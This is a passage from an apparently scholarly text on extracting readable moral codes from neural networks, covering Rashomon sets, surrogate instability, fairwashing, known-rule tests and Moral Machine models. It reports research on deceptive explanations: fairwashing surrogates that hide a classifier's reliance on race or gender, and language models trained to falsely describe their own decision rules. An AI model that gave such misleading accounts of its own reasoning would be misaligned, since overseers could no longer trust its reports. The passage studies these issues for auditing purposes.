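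None of this implies that short rules will have high fidelity to a network trained on moral verdicts. People may disagree about a case, but a trained classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it sees that case. Its answers therefore contain no noise, and the argument about noise doesn't apply to a surrogate that imitates them. The smoothing that Kodavanti and colleagues suspect in their networks might still make imitation easier. A short code could match the network's accuracy on human verdicts and still disagree with it on a large share of the contested cases.

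## Many rule sets that fit one network equally well

When many models fit the same data, a simple one is probably among them, but it is then hard to say which of them describes a given network. The lying network shows this on a small scale. It condemns a lie outside a game unless the lie saves a life and breaks no promise. Each of these rules agrees with it on 15 of the 16 cases:

- A lie outside a game is wrong.
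- A lie outside a game is wrong if it doesn't save a life.
- A lie outside a game is wrong if it breaks a promise.

Each rule gets a different case wrong, so any two of them disagree on two cases. They also imply different reasons, since promises are irrelevant under the rule about saving lives, and whether the lie saves a life is irrelevant under the rule about promises.

A gap in the cases can completely hide such a difference. Suppose none of the researcher's cases combines saving a life with a promise, which leaves 12 of the 16. The rule about saving lives now agrees with the network on every case, and a method that favors short rules will rank it above the exact rule, which is longer. It fails only on a lie outside a game that saves a life and breaks a promise, which is arguably the one hard case in the example. The 12 cases leave four verdicts open, so 2⁴ = 16 different codes fit them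 perfectly.

The researcher could run the network on the missing cases. That is easy with four features, but with thirty there are too many cases to run them all, and the researcher may not know which to try. If the network's own training examples had the same gap, its outputs for those cases might also be accidents of training.

### Rashomon sets

Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define the set of good models precisely. They score each tree t by

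Obj(t) = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

The Rashomon set for a margin ε contains every tree with

Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(t*),

where t* is usually the best tree. For example, if λ is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and misclassifies 30 per cent of cases, it scores 0.35. A margin of 10 per cent then admits every tree that scores 0.385 or less, such as one with eight leaves that misclassifies 30.5 per cent. If the network's answers replace the recorded ones, the set contains every tree that imitates the network almost as well as the best one does.

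Listing the set is hard because there are so many trees. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4. TreeFARMS, an algorithm by Xin and colleagues, builds trees piece by piece and discards most of them early. It works out the best score each unfinished tree could still reach. Suppose the finished leaves of a four-leaf tree already misclassify 36 per cent of all cases. The tree would score at least 0.40 even if its other leaves made no mistakes, so in the example above the algorithm drops it and every tree that could grow from it.

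In 46 seconds TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ good trees for MONK-2, a puzzle from the same family as MONK-3. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random found 488 different trees, and other methods found about 20,000, most of them outside the Rashomon set. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, with λ at 0.005 and a margin of 15 per cent, the Rashomon set had 10¹² trees. Not all of them are rival explanations, because asking the same questions in a different order can give a different tree with the same predictions. But Rudin's three rules for predicting arrest clearly had many rivals.

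Newer methods make such sets easier to use. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method that lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAXIS, which rules out a question if a quick method can't complete the tree within the margin. PRAXIS usually finds almost all the good trees and is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) describes a way to check a planned decision against all the good trees without listing them.

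Rashomon sets may be smaller for trees that imitate a network than for trees trained on records of human behaviour, because a network's answers contain no noise. But researchers often accept extracted rules with a fidelity of 85 or 90 per cent when a longer list would do better, and such a wide margin can admit many different rule sets.

### Trees that change with the sample

Query-based methods usually return one tree, and chance can determine which one. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) extracted 100 trees from the same random forest, using a new random sample of queries each time. Their method would also work on a network. When two questions are almost equally good, a slightly different sample can reverse their order, and a different question near the top changes everything below it.

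Their remedy is to keep querying until a statistical test indicates that a fresh sample would probably lead to the same question. On artificial data, all 100 trees had the same structure only when the algorithm could use up to a million queries per question, whereas TREPAN guarantees only 1,000. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95 per cent of cases on average, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million queries hardly improved that agreement, so a researcher who looked only at fidelity would not have noticed the instability.

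They also applied the method to a questionnaire for severe depression, with 88 questions and 836 patients. With the extracted tree, a patient answers at most five questions, and the tree's predictions match the forest's about 90 per cent of the time. Even with up to 500,000 queries for each question in the tree, the same structure appeared in only 86 of 100 runs.

Zhou and colleagues point out that instability matters less if the tree will replace the classifier, but that an explanation of the original classifier should be reproducible. Reproducibility is not enough, because a stable method may always choose the same tree even though another with nearly the same fidelity might give different reasons.

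Copies of a network can also give different predictions for the same person. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) trained one network to imitate another on three tasks with census data. They then randomly switched off between 1 and 10 per cent of the copy's units, making 5,000 variants at each of ten settings. With one of their two copying methods, fidelity stayed above 91 per cent on every task. Yet the variants gave conflicting predictions for between 20 and 100 per cent of people.

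The 100 per cent figure counts a person if even one of thousands of variants disagrees with the original copy about them, so it can be high even when each variant disagrees about few people. With few units switched off, no single variant disagreed with the copy about more than 10 per cent of people when predicting income, or more than 5 per cent when predicting employment. Similarly, in the lying example, each of the three rules is wrong about a different one of the 16 cases, so three cases have a rule that gets them wrong.

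### Explanation methods that disagree

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six methods, including LIME, to a network that predicted whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high-risk. Each method ranked the seven features by importance. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

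The methods disagreed more on a network that sorted news articles, where the features were words. On photographs, LIME and another method that also used image patches as features agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of the disagreement is probably not error, because the methods measure different things. LIME fits a weighted sum to altered copies of a case, while other methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input.

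People who use these methods rarely treat them as answering different questions. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate study, people either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

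*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. This may help someone building a new network, but it can't show which explanation of an existing network is right.

### Fairwashing

Someone with many faithful surrogates to choose from can pick a flattering one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named this practice and wrote an algorithm for it, LaundryML. It adapts CORELS, the method behind Rudin's three rules, to search for the rule lists with the lowest value of

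(1 − β) × disagreement with the classifier + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a given prediction. The algorithm produces 50 candidate rule lists for each setting of β and λ. The researchers chose the list with the highest fidelity among those that were at most half as unfair as the classifier. The classifiers were random forests, though the algorithm also worked on a neural network.

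| | Predicting high income | Predicting reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the chosen rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Unfairness of the forest | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Importance of the protected feature in the forest | 2nd (gender) | 5th (race) |
| Importance of the protected feature in the rule list | last | 13th |

These fidelities need a baseline. A rule that predicted a low income for everyone would probably agree with the forest most of the time and would have zero unfairness. The result for reoffending is weak even without this comparison.

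Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later made a stronger case in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets and several kinds of classifier, including neural networks. They looked for weighted-sum surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the classifier. The fidelity of these surrogates was above 92 per cent for income, 96 for a bank's marketing campaign, 81 for reoffending and 90 for credit default, only slightly lower than that of surrogates chosen without regard to fairness. Fidelity also stayed high for people whose data the researchers had not used to build the surrogates, so an auditor could not expose the fairwashing just by testing fidelity on new cases.

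One surrogate matched a neural network's income predictions in 95 per cent of cases, and those of three other classifiers in 93 to 95 per cent. Because it fits all four models so well, it probably describes patterns in the data that they all learned and gives little information about how any one of them works.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate with perfect fidelity, one that matches the classifier on every case, can still mislead people about it. This can happen when other features reveal a protected one. If everyone in the data who lives in a certain district belongs to one ethnic group, a rule about the district can stand in for a rule about the group.

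They tested the effect on experts in law and criminal justice, using a classifier for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. Their surrogate left out both and used features that seemed acceptable, such as previous time in jail. Experts who saw the surrogate were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier than those who saw its actual rules.

A true explanation can still mislead. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income. This could be true, but she would also have got it if she had belonged to the favoured group.

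### Which code a moral network follows

Suppose a network judges 1,000 stories, and in most of them the harmful acts are also deceitful. One researcher extracts the code "harming people is wrong", and another extracts "deceiving people is wrong". Both codes match the network's verdicts on 950 stories. They disagree on the other 50, which are about harmless lies and openly harmful acts, and the network's verdict matches each code on 25 of them. Each code therefore has a fidelity of 97.5 per cent, but they give different reasons for almost every condemnation. This can happen even if both researchers are honest, because someone who already thinks that morality is about harm may stop searching once they find a code that mentions it.

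One response is that there is no fact about which code the network follows. Its verdicts are compatible with more than one rule, as the pupil's answers were before he reached 1000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related argument. It treats an explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of questions about a system, including what would happen if someone changed part of it. If several incompatible surrogates answer these questions equally well, better estimates of uncertainty won't by themselves provide a way to choose between them.

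Two codes can even agree on every possible case and still give different reasons, as Horty's defaults and the FOLD-style rule about lying do. No query can distinguish them, and a network that computes weighted sums may contain nothing that corresponds to either. But this argument doesn't apply to the codes about harm and deceit, because they disagree about harmless lies. The network's answers show that neither code is correct, and further queries could show what a better one must include.

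Another response is that the network's internal mechanism determines which rule set is right. Lakkaraju and Bastani knew that their bail classifier relied on race, however well a surrogate without race matched it, because they had built the classifier. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) similarly distinguishes *external fidelity*, agreement in outputs, from *internal fidelity*, agreement in how the model reaches them. Researchers can sometimes test the mechanism directly, as Gao and colleagues did by changing a model's record of a quotation mark. If changing only a unit that tracks deceit reversed a moral network's verdict on a story, this would be evidence that deceit mattered to the verdict. A surrogate's external fidelity can't provide that evidence.

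Finding such a unit is slow work, even in models trained to be readable. A large network may have no part that represents harm or deceit, and if its internal workings can be described equally well in several ways, we are again left with several rule sets that fit equally well.

A more cautious response is to trust only what all the good codes have in common, since this doesn't depend on the sample or on who chose the code. Xin and colleagues did this for data on whether people would accept a coupon for a bar. They measured how much each good tree relied on each feature, and in every tree the most important feature was how often the person went to bars. The three rules about lying also all permit everything except lies outside games, and so does the network.

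But this approach can miss the reasons that matter most. Some faithful surrogates for the income classifier barely used gender, even though the classifier relied on it heavily, so reliance on gender is not common to all of them. The shared part also shrinks as the margin widens. The codes about harm and deceit share no reasons, although they agree on most verdicts.

A network's internal mechanism seems the best guide to its reasons, because only the mechanism could reveal a feature that a faithful surrogate leaves out. Until researchers can read the mechanism, several codes that fit the network well are more useful than one, because researchers can test the network on cases where the codes disagree. If one code condemns harmless lies and another permits them, the network's verdicts on harmless lies will count against at least one of the codes.

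## Tests on networks whose rules were known beforehand

Testing a network on cases where two codes disagree can show that one of them is wrong, but not how much of the true code is still missing. Some researchers therefore choose the rule themselves, train a network on cases that follow it, and check what extraction recovers. If extraction fails, it can't be because there was no rule. Towell and Shavlik's DNA networks also began with known rules, but training on real examples changed the networks, so nobody knew exactly which rules they followed afterward.

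### A benefit rule that networks learned only in part

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. Claimants qualify if they meet all six conditions:

1. They are at least 60 if female, or 65 if male.
2. They paid at least four of their last five contributions.
3. They are married to the patient.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
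5. They have no more than 3,000 in capital.
6. They live near the hospital if the patient is staying there, or far from it if the patient is an out-patient.

These conditions depend on 12 facts, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. Half of the 2,400 training cases met every condition. For each condition, the other half included 200 cases designed to fail it, with their remaining facts chosen at random.

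Three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, correctly classified between 98.75 and 99.25 per cent of 2,000 new cases. Bench-Capon then varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100 while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Two of the networks granted the benefit at almost any age. The third, which was the least accurate, took age into account but set the threshold far too low. All three ignored the condition about distance.

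The networks could score well without checking every condition because a random claimant who fails one condition usually fails another too. A network that checks only four conditions rejects the 800 cases designed to fail one of those four. It also rejects most of the 400 designed to fail a different condition, because each condition it checks rules out about half of the remaining cases. Only 25 cases get through, so the network is right on about 99 per cent of the 2,400. When Bench-Capon tested the networks on cases that failed exactly one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent.

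These networks had learned only part of the rule, so even a perfect extraction method would have returned an incomplete one, and anyone comparing that with the real rule would have wrongly blamed the method. Leandro's formula for the MONK-3 puzzle lacked a condition for the same reason. A test of extraction therefore needs evidence that the network learned the whole rule, and high accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence of that.

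Bench-Capon also tried to read the rule from a network by reversing it, so that it took the verdict as input and produced the claimant's facts as output. Of the 12 facts that stood out most, ten were relevant and two were not. The two relevant facts missing from the list were distance and the type of patient, which affect a claim only in combination. The list also did not show how the facts combine, for example that any four of the five contributions are enough.

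### Testing each condition separately

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and a separate test set for each of the two difficult conditions. In each test set, only the condition in question could decide the claim. They ran every experiment 50 times, with 2,400 or 50,000 training cases. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, for networks with one hidden layer:

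| Training cases | Ordinary new cases | New cases that fail one condition | Age and sex | Distance and type of patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 that fail at most one condition | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 that fail at most one condition | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Half the claimants in the distance test qualified for the benefit, so a network that always granted it would score 50 per cent. Networks learned the two difficult conditions better from 2,400 well-chosen cases than from 50,000 ordinary ones, but choosing those cases requires knowing the conditions in advance.

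When Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to the two difficult conditions and removed the irrelevant facts, the networks learned both conditions almost perfectly from either kind of training. Bench-Capon calculated that ignoring one of only two conditions would lower accuracy on ordinary cases to about 87.5 per cent. High accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that a network has learned the rule when the rule is short.

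Another test used a real rule with exceptions, the Dutch law on when someone must pay for damage they caused. The law has five conditions that depend on ten yes-or-no facts, so there are 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about a third of the possibilities, were right on 98 to 99 per cent of new cases. Yet when the person was not legally responsible for the act, the networks with three hidden layers still predicted that payment was due about 87.5 per cent of the time. With 5,000 training cases, which covered every possibility, the networks learned this condition almost perfectly.

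Explanation methods detected only some of these gaps. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, applied LIME and SHAP to the benefit networks. SHAP divides the credit for each answer among the features. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, it ranked neither sex nor type of patient among the 20 most important features, which correctly suggested that the network had not learned the two conditions. For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP ranked distance and type of patient as important, although the network was right on only 64 per cent of the cases that depended on them. A ranking of features can't show that a network is using the right features in the wrong way, as this one was.

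### Decision trees inside language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested extraction on much larger networks. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to answer yes or no according to a random decision tree. Each case had ten named fields. In one scenario, the model used a car's brand, price, condition and seven other facts to decide whether to buy it. The trees were one to four questions deep, and every path through a tree of depth d asked about the same d fields.

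The researchers kept only models that were more than 95 per cent accurate on new cases. This avoids most of the problem that Bench-Capon found. The questions split the cases roughly evenly, so each of the 16 branches of a depth-4 tree covers about 6 per cent of cases. A model that got a whole branch wrong would usually have missed the 95 per cent threshold.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received the model's answers to ten random cases and, in most conditions, the output of one interpretability tool for those cases. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule from this information, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other cases to measure its fidelity to the model.

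The researchers also scored how well the fields in each extracted rule matched those in the true tree, using an F1 score that penalises both missing and wrongly included fields. If the true tree uses four fields and the extracted rule uses three, two of which are correct, the score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or 57 per cent.

These are the results for models that had no training in explaining their answers:

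| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field score, answers only | 92.5% | 75.5% | 44.5% | 34.0% |
| Field score, sparse autoencoder | 91.7% | 72.3% | 50.6% | 38.0% |
| Field score, RelP | 98.6% | 90.2% | 67.9% | 56.7% |
| Fidelity, answers only | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| Fidelity, RelP | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |

RelP was the most successful tool. It estimates how much each word in the input contributes to the model's preference for "yes" over "no", then adds up these contributions for each field. A simpler method, which measures how sensitive that preference is to small changes in each word, came second. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that translates the model's intermediate values into words did about as well as using no tool.

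Zhong and colleagues found a reason for the difference by analysing the scores the tools gave each field. Whether a field was part of the tree explained about 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. For the other kinds of tool, it explained at most about 2 per cent. The scores from some of those tools depended mostly on which field was being scored, so they reflected the question put to the model more than how the model answered it.

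The researchers then had an AI agent try to improve on these methods. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, its best version had a field score of 80.5 per cent on the other two scenarios, compared with 77.5 per cent for RelP. The agent found no new kind of evidence inside the models.

Much of the loss at depth 4 comes from the small number of queries. Ten random cases miss on average about 6 per cent of the branches of a depth-2 tree, 26 per cent at depth 3 and 52 per cent at depth 4. With ten cases, someone who knew every question in a depth-4 tree would still have to guess the answers on about half its branches, and would reach a fidelity of only about 74 per cent. Fifty random cases would miss only about 4 per cent of the branches, and every method improved as the number of cases rose from 3 to 50. TREPAN makes far more queries, so Pando's figures are weak evidence of how TREPAN would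 perform on these models.

Zhong and colleagues trained other models to describe their own rules, either truthfully or by citing a tree with entirely different fields. Asking the models for their reasons gave an average field score of 80.5 per cent when the descriptions were truthful, higher than any tool's score. When the descriptions were false, the score was 56.2 per cent, below the 64.2 per cent obtained from the models' answers alone.

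### Addition in an unfamiliar form

A network can also follow a rule that is easy to state but almost impossible to express in the extraction method's format. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised these pairs, but after about 10,000 rounds of training it became almost perfect on the rest, a delayed success that researchers call *grokking*.

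The network adds by rotation, as a clock does. On a clock face, eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 hours is one full turn plus three. The network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It combines the angles for a and b with the standard trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)).

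This score is highest when c is the correct remainder, but with a single value of w, some wrong answers score almost as high. With w = 14 × 2π/113, for example, an answer eight places away from the correct one scores 0.998, while the correct one scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of w. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer eight places away scores about 1.4.

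Nanda and colleagues confirmed this reading by changing the network. Removing the five frequencies left it doing no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A formula with only these five terms explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

A decision tree is a very poor way to express this rule. Suppose each question is about one of the two numbers, such as "is a greater than 56?" Any leaf that contains two different pairs must also contain two pairs with different sums, so a tree that matches the network perfectly needs a separate leaf for each of the 12,769 pairs. A leaf that covers m values of a and n values of b can be right about at most √(mn) pairs, so a tree with L leaves has a fidelity of at most √L/113. With 100 leaves, that is less than 9 per cent.

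If the network handled larger numbers with a larger divisor, the perfect tree would have to grow, but the rule would still fit in one sentence. Someone who looked only at trees might therefore wrongly conclude that there was no code.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with 512 hidden units that adds numbers and gives the remainder after division by 23. Each unit's weights follow a single wave, and its output is a noisy signal about the answer. The noise cancels only when the units' outputs are added together. No unit computes the answer on its own, so translating the network one unit at a time would not reveal the rule.

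Even researchers who know the rule can misread how a network carries it out. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the trigonometric account to other mathematical operations, including combining permutations (reorderings of a list). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later researchers trained networks on permutations under the same conditions and found a different method.

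A formula that closely fits a network's outputs may not show which method the network uses. Some networks add with a variant of the clock method called "pizza", in which the strength of the correct answer depends heavily on how far apart the two numbers are. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the formula for each method explains 81 per cent of the variation in artificial data generated by the other. Telling the two apart requires a further test, such as measuring that dependence directly.

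Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism for rotation formed while the network was still failing on new pairs. To anyone querying it during that period, the network would have seemed only to have memorised its examples.

### How often extraction misses a known code

These experiments can be used to estimate a method's *miss rate*, the share of networks known to follow a code from which the method fails to recover that code. Pando comes closest to measuring one. At depth 1, the field score is 1.4 points short of perfect with RelP and 7.5 points short with the answers alone. At depth 4, it is 43 points short with RelP and 66 points short with the answers alone. If recovering the code means recovering the whole tree, including its thresholds, the miss rate at depth 4 is probably close to 100 per cent, since no method's rules agreed with the models on more than 61 per cent of cases on average.

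With ten random queries, failure to extract a code is strong evidence that a network doesn't follow a one-question tree, but almost no evidence that it doesn't follow a four-question tree. Extraction should work better with more queries, but it may work worse on real networks, whose inputs rarely come as ten labelled fields.

A rule's size should be measured by its length in the format the method uses. Modular addition is a very short rule in arithmetic but an enormous one as a decision tree, so a search limited to trees with 100 leaves would miss it every time. Applying a miss rate to another network therefore means assuming that its rule, if it has one, would be about as long in the same format. For a network trained on people's moral verdicts, nobody knows that length in advance.

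## Experiments on networks trained on moral judgments

Researchers have examined several networks trained on moral verdicts, from a classifier with a few dozen units to language models with billions of weights. In a few cases they measured how many of the networks' judgments a short list of rules could reproduce.

### Guarini's Moral Case Classifier

Guarini took up Dancy's suggestion that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. He trained the small network described earlier, which he calls the Moral Case Classifier, on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. The motives and consequences in these cases included revenge, self-defence and saving many innocent people.

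Some of the cases come from an example by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, because in both cases force has made one life depend on another. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, while abortion kills the fetus.

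In line with this reply, Guarini's training data labeled letting someone die to escape an imposed burden permissible and killing someone to escape one impermissible. Guarini trained the network on four cases of each type, and it classified all 33 test cases of each type the same way.

Guarini then looked at how the network represented the cases internally. For each case, the 24 hidden units produce 24 numbers, which we can treat as a point in 24-dimensional space. He used principal component analysis, which rotates the space so that the first axis is the direction in which the cases vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. The first axis neatly separated permissible from impermissible cases.

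To compare a case with a whole group, Guarini used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how spread out the group is:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the case, μ the centre of the group and S a matrix that records the group's spread in every direction. In one dimension, this is the distance to the centre divided by the standard deviation. By this measure, a case of killing to escape an imposed burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible.

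Guarini explains this with contributory standards. The network classified the bare case "Jack kills Jill", which had not been in its training, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a blank that the network had never seen, and added that freedom from an imposed burden resulted, it classified the case as permissible. So killing seems to count against an act and escaping a burden in its favour. He infers that escaping the burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, and that the final layer of weights keeps the direction of each contribution but changes its size, so that killing outweighs escaping the burden in the output.

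A holist could reply that killing to escape a burden counts against an act as an indivisible unit, whatever effect its parts have in other cases. Guarini answers that this would not explain how the cases are arranged in the space. Cases with more features like killing, revenge or the suffering of innocents generally lie further towards the impermissible end of the first axis, while self-defence, escape from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering move a case the other way.

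He thinks people's sense of similarity works in the same way. Suppose a large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, and the people inside can get out only by killing him. That case seems more like one in which they must seriously injure him than one in which they only have to ask him to push harder. This would be hard to explain if saving many lives reduced the moral weight of killing to nothing.

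The evidence from distances is weaker than it looks, because measuring distance in standard deviations makes a widely spread group "close" to almost everything. Suppose that on a single axis permissible cases centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and impermissible ones on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 7 is then 2.3 standard deviations from the permissible centre and 3 from the impermissible one, even though it lies much nearer to 10. Guarini accepts that other measures might give different results and does not insist on this one. The evidence from the blank verb is also doubtful, because an input the network has never seen may still push its answer one way or the other.

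Even if the analysis is right, the standards it finds fall short of a code because they fix only the direction in which a feature counts, and the amount can vary from case to case. Someone who knows that killing counts against an act and that escaping a burden counts in its favour still doesn't know which outweighs the other, so fidelity can't be measured until someone adds weights. The analysis also doesn't refute Dancy's own holism, since he accepts that features can count separately and claims only that their direction can change. Guarini had not yet checked whether features in the network strengthen or weaken one another, and he says he wouldn't be surprised if more complex networks behaved differently.

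### Forty million decisions about a car

The Moral Machine survey provides far more data, with roughly 40 million decisions from people in over 200 countries about which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, studied the 15 million decisions in which an empty car has to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They wanted a readable model that predicted these choices as well as a neural network did.

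Their readable model gives each side a value v. Every character on a side, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, adds a fixed amount. The side loses a fixed amount if the car must swerve to save it, and another if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The probability that a person saves the left side is then

e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right)).

If the left side is worth one unit more than the right, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will save it. Like the additive models described earlier, this model is a set of contributory principles, each with a fixed weight.

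The usual way to improve such a model is to look at the cases where it differs most from the data, but with a very large dataset the biggest differences are often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent made that choice. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the readable model with the network instead of the data.

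We can write the argument with f for the network and g for the readable model, as before. Let t be the true share of people who would make a choice, and let y be the recorded share, which is t plus noise with variance σ². Then, on average over the cases,

(y − g)² = (t − g)² + σ²,
(f − g)² = (t − g)² + 2(t − g)(f − t) + (f − t)².

The network is the better guide if the last two terms of the second line add up to less than σ², which happens once it has been trained on enough data. The method can't detect a mistake that the network and the readable model share, because f − g is then zero.

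The largest differences from the network were in dilemmas where the car would hit a person crossing illegally unless it swerved and hit an animal crossing legally. Most people swerved, and the network predicted this. The readable model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a principle that humans come before animals, whichever side they are on. They continued for four rounds, looking at the remaining differences and adding features by hand:

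| Model | Accuracy on new decisions |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and penalties | 75.6% |
| Round 1: six contrasts, such as young against old | 76.0% |
| Round 2: further contrasts, such as doctors against others | 76.4% |
| Round 3: combinations of two conditions | 76.4% |
| Round 4: combinations of three conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

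The gap in accuracy was small from the beginning. The model with characters and penalties had 22 weights and was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than a network with more than 3,000. The earlier argument about noise implies a small gap when each verdict comes from one person. Even a table of what people chose in each dilemma, tested on the same decisions it summarised, was right only 80.4 per cent of the time. Although the final model and the network were both 76.8 per cent accurate, they could still disagree on up to 46 per cent of cases.

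Several of the extra features are exceptions, which makes them more interesting than the extra accuracy. After the researchers added the principle that humans come before animals, the model began to make mistakes when the humans were criminals, so criminals needed a separate rule. A new experiment with a dog as the alternative confirmed the effect. In all 18 comparisons, people saved criminals less often than other humans, by 11 to 28 per cent.

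Another exception concerned children. Suppose people choose between a girl and an old woman, and then between the same two with an adult woman added to each side. The original model predicts the same choice both times, because the addition raises both values equally. People did choose in much the same way, except when the girl's side was crossing illegally. They then penalised that side more if an adult was with her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking a rule they may not understand. In their experiment, three of the four differences they had predicted were statistically significant. The weight of illegal crossing therefore depends on who is crossing, though the rule is still short.

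The survey limits what these results show about morality. The six contrasts added in the first round were ones the survey's designers had deliberately built into the dilemmas, so the network had partly recovered the questionnaire's design. The readable model also reproduces judgments that few people would want in a moral code. For example, when there is no crossing signal and the car is heading towards a fat person rather than an athlete, respondents treat the fat person almost as if he were crossing illegally.

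### Inside a network trained on the same survey

The transformer in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* has two layers and about 104,000 parameters. It correctly predicted 77.1 per cent of held-out Moral Machine decisions, and larger versions reached at most 77.5 per cent. The paper covers a different part of the survey from Agrawal and colleagues, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest a similar ceiling on accuracy.

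The researchers first estimated how much each character affected the network's choice, using 20,000 artificial dilemmas and controlling for group size. A pregnant woman on one side raised the network's preference for saving that side by about 12 percentage points, and a girl raised it by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10 and a homeless person by 4. Ordinary men and women made almost no difference.

They then looked for where these preferences arose. The preference for law-abiding people over criminals correlated most strongly with how much one part of the first layer attended to the characters, and the preference for humans over animals with how much a part of the second layer did. Preferences about age and social role appeared in both layers. These are correlations, so they don't show that changing either part would remove the corresponding preference.

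The researchers measured fidelity directly by giving each character a fixed weight, calculated from the network's choices between pairs, and adding up the weights on each side. The side with the higher total matched the network's choice in 92.1 per cent of 350,000 test cases. Always naming the more common side would have matched it in 77.7 per cent. A list of at most 23 numbers therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement. Interactions like the one between childhood and illegal crossing may explain some of the remaining 7.9 per cent.

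The researchers had less success finding the mechanism behind these totals. In one part of the second layer, the values of 45 of the 256 units closely tracked which side had the higher total. Switching these units off lowered agreement with the totals only from 92.1 to 90.8 per cent. Switching off as many random units had almost no effect, so the 45 units do contribute, but most of the computation must happen elsewhere. The weights therefore describe the network's choices well but do not show how it makes them.

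### Contexts in which an act's standing changes

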